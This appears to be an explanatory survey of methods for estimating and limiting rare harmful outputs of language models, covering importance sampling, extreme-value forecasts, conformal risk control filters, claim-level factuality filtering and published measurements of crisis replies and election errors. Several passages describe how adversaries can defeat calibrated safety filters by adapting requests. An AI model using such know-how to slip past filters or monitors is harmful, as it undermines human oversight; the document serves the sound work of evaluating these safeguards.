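The small constant ε keeps the measure finite at zero, and α sets the penalty for underestimates. When ε is negligible, a tenfold underestimate and a tenfold overestimate receive the same penalty at α = 1.5. At α = 2, the underestimate's penalty is 4.8 times the overestimate's.

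Parulekar and Liu used it to compare methods for rare requests on models with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. With α = 1.5, their method did best on two models and tied on the third. With α = 2, an older method did best because it tends to overestimate. A provider deciding whether a model is safe to release might prefer the older method. To decide which of many small risks to fix first, a provider would want the less biased estimates.

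### From tested requests to new ones

Some of the requests users send will be riskier than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to forecast how risky the worst requests will be. They found that −log *Q*(*n*), where *Q*(*n*) is the risk that only one request in *n* exceeds, tends to fall as a power of *n*, shrinking by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

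Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 10 has a risk above 10⁻⁸, one in 100 has a risk above 10⁻⁴, and the worst has a risk of about 10⁻². The exponents 8, 4 and 2 halve at each step. The next two should be 1 and 0.5, so the worst request in 10,000 would have a risk of about 10%, and the worst in 100,000 about 32%. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

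Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* tests a method that fits a curve to only the riskiest requests in a sample. For requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasts of the highest risk among 90,000 requests, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, some as small as 100 requests, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests. On multiple-choice questions about behaviors such as seeking power, forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

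To save computing, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, although a model could phrase the same information in many other ways. Angell and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could estimate the risk of any harmful reply with a more reasonable amount of computing.

Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast. If *F*(τ) is the share of tested requests with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds τ is 1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ. For instance, if 1% of tested requests have a risk above 10%, 100 new ones have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. When the researchers used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the rest, the forecasts matched the results well. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly all the "new" requests were variants of ones they had already measured. The formula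 also can't forecast risks higher than any in the test, which requires an extrapolation like that of Jones and colleagues.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most 500,000 requests, but a service that handles 2.5 billion requests a day would need a forecast for 5,000 times as many. The researchers also assume that future requests will resemble past ones, while attackers who adapt to the model will try to send requests that don't.

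### Access, judges and real traffic

An outside auditor usually cannot apply these methods to a commercial model without the provider's help. Importance sampling needs the probability of each reply under the real model, and Angell and colleagues' version also needs the model's internals. Weighted ensemble sampling can work with the judge's score alone, but the auditor must still be able to stop a reply partway and continue it several times, and the estimates are generally less accurate.

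None of the methods corrects the judge's errors, and importance sampling can magnify them. In the example with 500 draws, the altered model gives harmless replies 80% of the time, so each has a weight of 0.9999 / 0.8, or about 1.25. Wrongly flagging one of them would add 1.25 / 500 = 0.25% to the estimate, 25 times the true risk. Correcting statistically for the judge's error rates would require far too many human verdicts when violations are this rare. People could instead check the 100 or so flagged replies, for about $32 at the earlier price of 32 cents each. That would remove the false alarms but would not find violations the judge had missed.

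The estimates also come from small sets of questions that Angell and colleagues chose as likely to cause trouble, because ordinary questions almost never produce the faults they were measuring. They tested single requests and replies, without long conversations or models that reason before answering. To estimate prevalence, a provider would have to draw requests at random from its own traffic and estimate the risk of each. This works well if many requests each carry a small risk, because even a small sample would include some of them. But if one request in 10,000 has a 1% risk and the rest have none, prevalence is 1 in a million, and a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing no risky requests.

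## What a calibrated filter can guarantee

An audit shows how often violations have occurred. To promise a limit on future violations, a provider needs a filter with a threshold set from judged examples. Conformal risk control, a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues, sets the threshold so that the expected error on new, similar outputs stays below a chosen level. The filter stays within this limit by abstention, or withholding every output that scores below the threshold.

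### Setting the threshold

The provider starts with a score for each output that is higher when the output seems more reliable. The score might be a classifier's estimate that the output is acceptable, the probability the generator gave to its own words, or the share of repeated attempts that produce the same answer. The provider then draws a random sample of outputs, and people or a reliable program judge each one. These judged outputs form the calibration set. For every possible threshold, the provider works out the harm the filter would have let through and picks the most permissive threshold that satisfies

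*n* / (*n* + 1) × observed risk + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

Here *n* is the size of the calibration set, α is the chosen limit, and the observed risk is the average loss per judged output. The loss is 0 for an output that is acceptable or withheld and 1 for a released failure (a violation or a wrong answer), and it can be in between for a partly wrong output. If every loss is 0 or 1, the rule simplifies to (failures + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α, the form used in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

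Suppose a provider judges 999 outputs and wants a limit of 1%. The rule allows nine failures, since (9 + 1) / 1,000 is exactly 1%. The results at four thresholds might be:

| Release if the score is at least | Outputs released | Failures released | (Failures + 1) / 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 950 | 24 | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 900 | 14 | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 800 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 600 | 3 | 0.4% |

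The provider would choose 0.8 and from then on withhold about 20% of outputs.

The rule works because of a property called exchangeability. If the next user's output comes from the same source as the 999 judged ones, every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely, so the next output is equally likely to be any of them. If the filter would release at most ten failures among the 1,000, the chance that the next output is one of those failures is at most 1%. Because nobody has judged the next output yet, the rule counts it as a failure, which allows at most nine among the 999 judged ones.

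The method also requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss. As Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Policy Control*, this lets the provider start with a permissive threshold, raise it step by step, and stop at the first one that satisfies the rule.

Very low limits require very large calibration sets. Even with no failures, the left side of the rule is 1 / (*n* + 1), so a limit of 1 in a million requires at least 999,999 judged outputs. At the earlier price of 32 cents each, judging them would cost about $320,000. One released failure among them would raise the requirement to 1,999,999 outputs.

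Dobriban uses the same reasoning to limit how often a filter withholds an output. Suppose a provider wants to refuse at most 5% of requests and has risk scores for 999 past outputs. It sets the threshold at the 950th lowest score, and the chance that a new output scores higher is at most 50 in 1,000. No one has to judge the outputs, because the provider only ranks their scores, but this method does not limit the failure rate. The provider can choose the failure rate or the refusal rate, and the quality of the score then determines the other.

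### Errors among all requests and among released outputs

The 1% limit in the example applies to all requests, including those that got no answer. The filter released nine failures for 999 requests, or 0.9%, but these made up 1.1% of the 800 outputs that users received. The gap is larger in an example from Sun and colleagues, where a system accepts 10 of 100 answers and two of those are wrong. The error rate is 2% among all requests but 20% among accepted answers. A filter that released only one output per 100 requests would meet a 1% limit on all requests even if every output it released were wrong.

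Most users would probably take a promised error rate to mean the rate among the answers they get. That rate is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it. If the ten highest-scoring outputs include one failure, a threshold that releases only those ten gives an error rate of 10%, while a looser one might give 1%.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, deals with this by starting at the strictest threshold that releases at least 20 judged outputs. The procedure tests that threshold, then looser ones in turn, and stops at the first that fails. Prinster and colleagues instead accept a threshold only if every stricter one also satisfies the limit. Their guarantee assumes that swapping one calibration example for another would have little effect on the result.

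### Three kinds of limit

The basic rule limits the average failure rate across calibration sets. If many providers each judged 999 outputs and set their thresholds this way, their filters would have an average failure rate of at most 1%. A single provider's filter could still exceed that limit. With a finely graded score, about 46% of such calibration sets would lead to a filter with a true failure rate above 1%, and about one in fifteen to a rate above 1.5%.

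A provider can instead ask for a limit that holds with a stated probability, such as 90%, but it then has to leave a margin for an unlucky sample. For 90% confidence that the true failure rate at a given threshold is at most 1%, a sample of 999 judged outputs could contain only five failures instead of nine. A limit of 1 in a million would require about 2.3 million judged outputs without a failure at 90% confidence, or about three million at 95%, as in an ordinary audit.

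The most demanding kind of limit is anytime-valid, meaning that it holds at every moment. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hospital that runs its own medical question-answering model and retrains it every week. Under its contract, at most 5% of the answers it releases may fail an automatic check of doses, contraindications and references to guidelines. A cluster of failures in the first thousand answers would breach the contract even if the yearly average were excellent, so the hospital needs an anytime-valid limit on its own running failure rate. Khosravi and Huo prove such a limit, equal to the target rate α plus a margin that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 / √*N*, where *N* is the number of answers released so far. Because of the margin, a hospital that must stay strictly within 5% would have to set α below 5%.

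These limits apply to the overall failure rate, not to any particular output. Suppose 95% of requests are easy and never lead to a failure, while the other 5% are hard and lead to one 20% of the time. The overall rate is 1%, so the filter meets a 1% limit even though users who make hard requests face a much higher risk. A user who knows only the overall limit cannot tell which kind of request they have made.

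As with an audit, the limits also cover only the failures that the judge recognizes.

### How much a filter must withhold

If the generator's failure rate is above the target, the filter has to withhold some outputs, and simple arithmetic gives the minimum. Let μ be the failure rate before filtering, α the target among released outputs, and *w* the share withheld. Failures among released outputs can make up at most α(1 − *w*) of all outputs. Failures among withheld outputs can make up at most *w*, which happens when every withheld output is a failure. Together these must account for all the failures, so μ ≤ α(1 − *w*) + *w*. Solving for *w* gives the abstention floor:

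*w* ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

Kotte applies this to a model with 72 billion parameters that picks out names of people, places and organizations in news articles, with an error rate of 24%. To meet a target of 10%, a filter must withhold at least 0.14 / 0.90, or 15.6%, of outputs. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 240 failures, a perfect filter would withhold 156 failures and release the other 844 outputs, of which 84 would be wrong, just under 10%.

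Real filters have to withhold more because their scores are imperfect. If a score were no better than chance, the released outputs would be wrong as often as the withheld ones, and the filter could meet its target only by withholding everything. Most of the scores Kotte tested on news articles were not much better than chance. The gap between the model's first and second choice of token, a common measure of confidence, ranked a better output above a worse one about 54% of the time, where 50% is chance. A score based on how many of ten repeated attempts agreed with the original answer ranked them correctly 71% of the time, but a provider using it has to generate ten extra outputs for each request.

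The floor hardly matters when violations are rare. A perfect filter could reduce a violation rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 by withholding only 0.09% of outputs. Collecting enough judged examples to show that the filter has achieved this reduction is harder.

### Kotte's tests of 716 configurations

Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight sets of questions. The tasks were extracting data into JSON (a standard format for structured data), finding names in text, answering factual questions and answering multiple-choice questions. Each configuration combined a model, a set of questions, one of six confidence scores and a target error rate of 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. A configuration counted as certified if the calibration data showed with 90% confidence that some threshold on the score kept the error rate among released outputs within the target.

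Three statistical tests certified 51, 72 and 80 of the 716 configurations. The table shows where the 80 came from. The error rates and floors are averages for the five smaller models.

| Task | Average error rate | Abstention floor at a 10% target | Configurations | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extracting data into JSON | 3% | 0% | 88 | 72 |
| Finding names in text | 46% | 40% | 324 | 4 |
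| Factual questions | 62% | 58% | 160 | 2 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 42% | 36% | 144 | 2 |

Nine in ten of the certified configurations were for JSON, where the models seldom made mistakes. No other task had a certified configuration at targets of 5% and 10%. The JSON documents also came from templates, so real ones might be harder. For the other tasks, the filter had to discard a large share of the outputs using a score that barely separated good outputs from bad ones. Larger models made fewer errors, but even the largest had an error rate above 10% on every task except JSON. When Kotte relaxed the target to 40%, the tests certified 28% of the configurations for finding names, 13% for factual questions and 19% for multiple choice. A filter that may be wrong 40% of the time is useful mainly for deciding what to check first.

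The choice of statistical test matters most when failures are rare. The test that certified 51 configurations adds the same margin to the observed error rate whether errors are rare or common. It needs about 15,000 outputs, with no failures among them, to certify a 1% limit. The test that certified 72 allows for how much the losses vary and needs about 700. The one that certified 80 treats the verdicts as a series of bets, as in the audits described earlier, and needs about 460. An exact binomial calculation needs only 230, but it works only when each output is judged either right or wrong.

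None of the 80 certified filters exceeded its target on the outputs from the same source that Kotte had set aside for testing. Over five random splits of the data, one of 409 certified filters did, while the guarantee would have allowed about 10%. The tests were therefore rather cautious. A tighter valid test certified 94 configurations but still left most of the 716 uncertified.

### When requests change

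Exchangeability fails under distribution shift, when requests or outputs change so that the calibration set no longer represents them. In the example with easy and hard requests, suppose a news event raises the share of hard ones from 5% to 25%. The failure rate then rises from 1% to 5%, even though the generator and the filter have not changed.

Users who adapt to the filter cause a more serious problem. Someone who finds a wording that gets a violation past the filter can send it thousands of times, and a calibration set collected earlier may contain nothing like it. Kotte proves that no filter that gets verdicts only on the outputs it releases can guarantee a limit on the failure rate among those outputs at every moment against arbitrary changes. The filter has to decide whether to release an output before anyone knows whether it is a failure. Unless the filter releases nothing, an adversary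 can therefore make the first released output a failure, which puts the failure rate at 100% at that moment.

Kotte's remedy is full feedback, meaning a verdict on every output, including those the filter withholds. The same adversary could still defeat this by sending harmless requests until the filter starts releasing outputs, then attacking. Kotte's theorem limits the average risk so far of all outputs that scored above a given threshold, whether or not the filter released them. This helps when requests drift, but it doesn't limit failures among released outputs when an attacker is determined.

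Kotte also tested filters that were calibrated on one kind of data and used on another. Filters for finding names were calibrated on news articles and used on social media posts or Wikipedia. Filters for factual questions were calibrated on trivia and used on questions people had typed into Google. The test covered 16 combinations of model and change in data, all with a 10% target. The models' error rates on the new data were 40% to 84%, so to meet the target a filter needed to withhold at least a third of the outputs, and usually much more.

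Error rates among released outputs exceeded the target in 14 of the 16 cases with a fixed threshold, and also in 14 with an adaptive threshold, which moves after each verdict. The exceptions released almost nothing. An anytime-valid monitor with full feedback had no violations, but only because it could not certify any threshold and withheld every output in all 16 cases. The same monitor did release outputs on easier tasks. At a 10% target, it released 65% of one model's JSON outputs, with no errors among them.

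The result for adaptive thresholds is weaker evidence than it looks. As Kotte describes the rule, the threshold falls after a released error, which makes the filter more permissive when it should become stricter. This would explain why the filter withheld only 1% of the smallest model's outputs on social media posts, where 53% of outputs were wrong. A rule that moved the threshold in the right direction would probably still have missed the target, because it would limit released errors to 10% of all requests. If it withheld half the outputs, 20% of the released outputs could be wrong.

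### What full feedback costs

Judging every output by hand would be too expensive for a large service. At 32 cents each, 2.5 billion judgments a day would cost $800 million. A small service with 1,000 outputs a day would pay $320 a day, which a hospital or a law firm might accept.

Judging only a random fraction of outputs is much cheaper than judging all of them. Khosravi and Huo show that their guarantee still holds in this case, but certifying a threshold may take proportionally longer. If certification takes 1,000 outputs with full feedback, judging one in 100,000 could require 100 million. As with audits, a large volume of outputs is an advantage. A service with 2.5 billion outputs a day produces 100 million in about an hour, and the judging would cost only about $320. A service with 1,000 outputs a day could wait 100 days even if it judged one in a hundred.

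In Khosravi and Huo's method, the limit remains valid if a provider judges only the outputs it releases to save money. But the filter can then never become more permissive, because the provider learns nothing about the outputs just below the current threshold. For the filter to loosen, reviewers also have to read outputs that no user will see, including some withheld because they looked dangerous.

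If a program can give the verdict, feedback takes almost no time. In one of Khosravi and Huo's tests, the check took 59 microseconds, compared with about 17 seconds to generate the output. But a provider with a check that fast could run it before release and withhold any output that fails. Their method is therefore most useful when the verdict comes too late for that, for instance when an expert reviews answers at the end of the day. In the experiments, the program compared answers with a known solution, which a real service would not have.

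### A filter for a model that keeps changing

Khosravi and Huo's method, Conformal Selective Acting, tests 15 possible thresholds at once, each with a series of bets like those in an anytime-valid audit. It certifies a threshold once that threshold's bets have won enough, and the filter uses the most permissive certified threshold. Certification is slow when the true failure rate is close to the target, and halving the gap makes it take about four times as long.

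The tests covered eight sets of specialist questions in medicine, finance, law, science and mathematics, and 480 streams of questions. The failure rate among released answers did not exceed the target in any stream. At the headline targets, which ranged from 5% to 25%, the filter released 52.7% of answers on average. In some cases it withheld far more than the minimum needed to meet the target. On one set of medical exam questions, the model failed 31.5% of the time and the target was 20%, so the abstention floor was about 14%. The filter withheld 61%, and only 11.4% of the released answers were wrong. A better score would have let it release more.

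In five further tests, the model was retrained between rounds on its own correct answers. The filter still stayed within its targets in all 100 runs and released at least half the answers, although these targets were looser, at 15% to 40%.

To simulate difficult conditions, Khosravi and Huo rearranged the questions in 16 adversarial orders. The filter again had no violations, but it released nothing in nine of the 16 cases, so their statement that the method always avoids total refusal doesn't hold for these tests. The tests only reordered existing questions, and an attacker who writes new ones after seeing what the filter lets through is a harder case. The proof also assumes that lower-scoring outputs are riskier and that a safe threshold stays safe. If a safe threshold might later become unsafe, the provider has to restart certification at intervals or accept a wider margin.

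### Giving more weight to similar requests

Another way to cope with drift is to rely more on past requests that resemble the current one. Opoku and Banahene (2026) tested this in *PromptShift-CRC*, using a method that predicts an upper limit on each output's risk score. If the current request is unlike any earlier one, the method relies on the most recent requests instead. It counts an error when an output's actual risk exceeds the predicted limit, and it adjusts its target after every verdict. A provider could withhold any output whose predicted limit is too high.

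Nearly all the benefit came from the adjustment after each verdict. Opoku and Banahene prove that this adjustment keeps the long-run error rate near the target whatever weights the method uses. With a target of 10% and the step size they used in most tests, the average error rate over *T* outputs is within 46 / *T* of the target, or two percentage points after 2,300 outputs. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the data, but it is weak over short periods. The error rate could be 20% for more than a hundred outputs in a row and still average out later.

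In one test, the language model GPT-2 continued 4,000 pieces of text, and a classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. The researchers arranged the texts so that the level of toxicity changed from time to time. The target error rate was 10%. Just after a change, the error rate was 14.4% with a fixed threshold, 9.5% with the weighted method, and between 9.3% and 10.0% with simple unweighted updating, depending on how many past outputs it used. An existing method that combines several step sizes matched or beat the weighted method in most tests. The main advantage of weighting was that nobody had to choose how many past outputs to use.

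Meeting the target did not make the filter useful. On multiple-choice questions, every method Opoku and Banahene tried would have withheld at least 99.9% of the answers, because the model was so often confidently wrong that the predicted limit was nearly always close to the maximum. They also derive a limit for a single request, but a provider can't use it as a certificate because it depends on how quickly risk can change between similar requests, which the method does not measure.

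A provider knows the exact size of the shift it causes by changing its own model. Prinster and colleagues use this knowledge to move gradually from an old model known to be safe to a new one. They compare how likely each model is to produce a given output, as in importance sampling, and limit how far the new model may depart from the old. The guarantee assumes that users and the rest of the world stay the same.

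### A limit on a whole cascade

Sun and colleagues extended conformal risk control to a cascade of generators. A small model answers first, and if its confidence is too low, the request goes to a larger model, and so on. The system accepts at most one answer per request, so the stages' error rates, measured as shares of all requests, add up to the system's error rate. The provider can therefore divide the total error limit among the stages and certify each one on its own calibration set. If a stage fails, the provider can tell which one to fix.

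Dividing the limit among the three stages requires more data. The calibration sets for the stages had 318, 318 and 384 questions. Under the basic rule, even with no errors, the lowest limits one could certify with them are 1/319, 1/319 and 1/385, which add up to about 0.9%.

The published results are for a much looser limit of 45%. Sun and colleagues chose it for the comparison because both their method and a single check of the whole system passed at that level on all three sets of questions. But the guarantee doesn't cover a limit chosen after seeing which ones pass. The 45% limit would also have been easy to meet on general-knowledge questions, where the smallest model was wrong only 25% of the time with no filter. The certified cascade was wrong 16.7% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the system with a single check, a difference of four questions in 300.

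The guarantee also leaves out some answers that users receive. If no model is confident enough, the system returns the most confident answer anyway and counts it as having no error. This did not change the reported error rate on the general-knowledge questions, but in a cascade that seldom accepts an answer, most of the errors could fall outside the guarantee. For safety policies, the system would have to withhold these answers.

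### What the assumptions are worth

Advocates value these methods because they need no model of the data. Prinster and colleagues point out that other ways of controlling risk depend on how well the user understands the problem, and that machine learning is most promising in important settings that people understand poorly. A conformal method treats the generator as a black box, so a provider can apply it to any model and state its tolerance for errors directly. Limiting risk does not always reduce performance. In one of Prinster and colleagues' experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit improved the results because the system wasted fewer tests on designs that could not work.

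Critics answer that the assumptions fail where safety matters most. Much of the evidence for this comes from the researchers who develop the methods. Kotte remarks that the tasks most in need of a guarantee are the hardest to certify, and the transfer tests show that a certified threshold can perform badly on new data. The basic method needs no model of the data, but it still assumes that future outputs will resemble past ones, which limits this advantage. The methods that relax this assumption need continuing feedback, and under difficult conditions they often protect users by releasing nothing.

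Both sides have a point, but about different kinds of failure. A company that extracts data from invoices receives similar documents every week, can check the results easily, and loses little by sending a doubtful invoice to an employee. A calibrated filter suits this company well, as long as the company recalibrates it when a supplier changes its forms. But when a filter is meant to block instructions for weapons, people look for the cases it gets wrong. A calibration set drawn from ordinary traffic would contain hardly any of their requests, and one built from past attacks would not be exchangeable with the next attack.

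## Text: claims, conversations and context

A calibrated filter needs a verdict on each output, but with text, the right amount to judge at once is not obvious. Reviewers can judge a sentence, a factual claim, a whole reply or a whole conversation. Their choice affects both the error rate they report and the kinds of harm they can notice.

### Choosing the unit of review

Smaller units of review give lower error rates. If each claim a chatbot makes is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, a reply with 20 claims has only a 36% chance of being entirely correct. The provider could correctly report 95% accuracy by counting claims or 36% by counting replies. Sentences are convenient for a guard that checks text during generation, but one sentence may contain several claims, and nobody can judge "It is safe with alcohol" without the earlier sentence that names the drug.

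Even a whole reply can be too small a unit to review. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his former wife moved away without telling him and will regret it. Over the next few days he asks which gyms in a certain town open before 6 a.m., how long the drive there takes, and what a private detective charges. A judge that reads one exchange at a time would pass every reply, though together they help him find her. In other conversations the harm builds up gradually. A user who suspects the neighbors of sending coded signals might get forty sympathetic replies, each vague enough to pass, and end up more convinced.

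The same reply can also be right for one user and wrong for another. "You can register at your polling place on Election Day" is true in Minnesota and false in Texas. A 1,200-calorie meal plan may suit a patient whose doctor has advised losing weight, but it could seriously harm someone with anorexia. A chatbot can ask which state the user lives in, but an eating disorder the user doesn't mention is much harder to detect. A provider that tried to detect one would have to collect more health information than most people would want it to have.

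OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short notes a model writes about earlier signs that a user may intend suicide, self-harm or violence. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe replies increased by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so if these increases are relative, 39% could mean a rise from 60% to 83% or from 20% to 28%. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes, which could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to a harmless user.

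Keeping notes also takes less computation than rereading the whole conversation. At 200 tokens per exchange, a judge that rereads everything after each reply reads 255,000 tokens over 50 exchanges, compared with 10,000 if it reads each exchange once.

### Removing doubtful claims

For factual errors, a provider can work with units smaller than the reply and delete only the claims it doubts. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a way to do this with a guarantee. A language model splits the reply into claims, and the system scores each one. Their best score comes from generating five more replies to the same question and counting how many repeat the claim. Suppose a chatbot writes a short biography of a novelist:

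| Claim | Repeated in | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She was Canadian | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| She taught in Toronto | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| She was born in 1931 | 3 of 5 | No |
| She had two sons | 2 of 5 | Yes |
| She won a Governor General's Award | 1 of 5 | No |

The lowest safe threshold for this reply is 4, just above the score of its highest-scoring false claim. At that threshold the filter removes both false claims, along with the correct claim about her sons.

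To set a threshold for future replies, the provider has people check every claim in a calibration set, then finds the lowest threshold that would remove all the false claims from each reply. With 49 replies and a target of 80%, it sorts these thresholds and uses the 40th lowest. A new reply's threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the chance that the filter removes all its false claims is at least 40 in 50. This is closely related to conformal risk control, with a loss of 1 for any reply that still contains a false claim.

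Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's replies to 50 prompts from each of three collections, and labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels:

| Task | Replies with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 25–30% | about 80% | about half |
| Questions typed into Google | 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
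| Mathematics problems | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

The biographies therefore lost half their content, and one in five still contained a false claim. With only 50 replies, an observed rate of 80% has a 95% interval of about 66% to 90%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a more accurate one would lose less text at the same target.

The filter can also damage a reply by removing something the rest depends on. In one test, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number *i*, got one of them wrong and gave the answer as 3*i*. The filter removed the errors, which left the user with correct steps and no answer. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) points out that Mohri and Hashimoto treat a reply as factual if each of its claims is true separately. If a reply recommends a painkiller and then warns people with kidney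 disease not to take it, a filter might delete the warning because its score was low. The remaining text would still count as factual but would be more dangerous. A language model also joins the remaining claims into sentences, and the guarantee assumes that it adds nothing.

### Choosing among whole replies

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) avoids these cuts by choosing among complete replies. The system generates 20 replies to a request. A second model estimates how likely each claim is to be correct if the claims before it are, and the system multiplies these estimates to score the whole reply. It then discards replies that score below a threshold and picks one of the rest at random, with some chance of saying it doesn't know instead.

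In their tests, "I don't know" had a weight of 0.1, and the 20 replies shared the remaining 0.9. If *k* replies pass the threshold, the chance of abstaining is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × *k* / 20).

The chance of an "I don't know" is 10% if all 20 answers pass, 18% if ten do, 53% if two do and 100% if none do. A question the model always answers perfectly would still get "I don't know" one time in ten. Multiplying the claims' scores also favors short replies, because five claims that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.77, while twenty have a product of 0.36.

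Emmenegger and colleagues set the threshold by calculating, for each calibration request, how often the system would give a reply containing a false claim. They require the average to stay below the chosen limit, with a small margin. They tested the method with a version of Llama 3.3 on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, over ten random splits of the data. Both this method and their version of Mohri and Hashimoto's met the targets across the range they tried.

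Which method gave more useful replies depended on the task. In mathematics, once the target reached 60%, cutting claims very often left an incomplete answer. The new method gave complete answers more often, and when it did answer, the share of complete answers rose with the target. When it gave a biography, the result was also better than the cut version. But averaged over all requests, GPT-5.4, which judged usefulness, rated the cut biographies higher because it rated a partial answer above a refusal. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to cutting, since Emmenegger and colleagues left out the step that rewrites the remaining claims as fluent text.

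The guarantee counts "I don't know" as correct, so, like the basic rule for calibrated filters, it limits the share of all requests that get a wrong answer, not the share of wrong answers among those users receive. In the biography test, answers from the new method were slightly more likely to contain errors than those left after cutting. GPT-5.4 also labelled the claims as true or false, checking the biographies against Wikipedia articles, so the measured rates depend on its accuracy. A calibration set with 20 replies for each of 632 biographies has 12,640 replies to label, which would be expensive to do by hand. Users would also have to wait until the system had scored all 20 replies before seeing anything. Generating the replies took about 30 seconds per request on one chip.

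### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

A sentence about a novelist is true or false whoever reads it. Replies to people in distress are much harder to judge, and OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is a rare attempt to measure them in real traffic. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad replies, which outside clinicians reviewed. It then estimated how common the signs were and how much an update to GPT-5 had reduced inadequate replies:

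| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in inadequate replies, real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in inadequate replies, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Adequate replies in a hard test, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

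The rows are not directly comparable because the clinicians compared the update with the older GPT-4o, while the hard test compared it with the previous GPT-5. For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, so 0.15% is about a million people. The estimate is based on what users wrote, so it misses people who hid their distress and includes some who were not in danger. OpenAI gives neither a sample size nor a margin of error for the traffic estimates, and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. False alarms alone could account for a large part of such estimates. If a detector wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, it would produce a rate of 0.01% even if nobody showed signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI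 acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

OpenAI also doesn't say what share of replies in real traffic still fell short after the update. A 65% fall would leave 7% of replies to these users inadequate if the share was 20% before the update, or 0.7% if it was 2%. At 2.5 billion messages a day, each percentage point of inadequate replies on suicide and self-harm is about 12,500 replies a day. The hard test doesn't provide the missing share, because OpenAI chose cases that were likely to go wrong and says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

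Judging the replies adds more uncertainty to that test than sampling does. Each part used more than 1,000 automatically graded conversations, and with that many, a score of 92% has a sampling error of less than two points either way. But when psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. Two clinicians who each rejected half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time.

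### Wrong answers about voting

Questions about voting usually have an answer in the official rules, so responses to them should be easier to judge. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a test commissioned by Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit Gardner founded. The digital firm Dewey Digital took common election questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. It collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races in the 2026 US midterm elections.

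In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated factual claim, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each of the seven services supplied the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. The services have very different numbers of users, so 13.9% is not the rate a typical voter would encounter.

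Gardner does not say how many October answers the researchers graded, whether people or a model graded them, or what the margin of error is. A random sample of 1,000 answers would give a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%, and a sample of 200 would give about 9% to 20%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because a chatbot that has one state's deadline wrong will tend to repeat the mistake whenever someone asks about that state.

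OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), announced six days before the results came out, describes adding data on deadlines and polling places to ChatGPT. The data comes from Democracy Works, which compiles it with election officials. Some of the October answers may predate this change.

The questions also represent searches in close races better than they represent conversations with chatbots. A search phrase lacks the earlier messages that might tell a chatbot where the user lives. The services did worse in Spanish, giving no usable answer to 32% of voting questions, compared with 14% for the same questions in English, though the Spanish test covered only four questions in three states.

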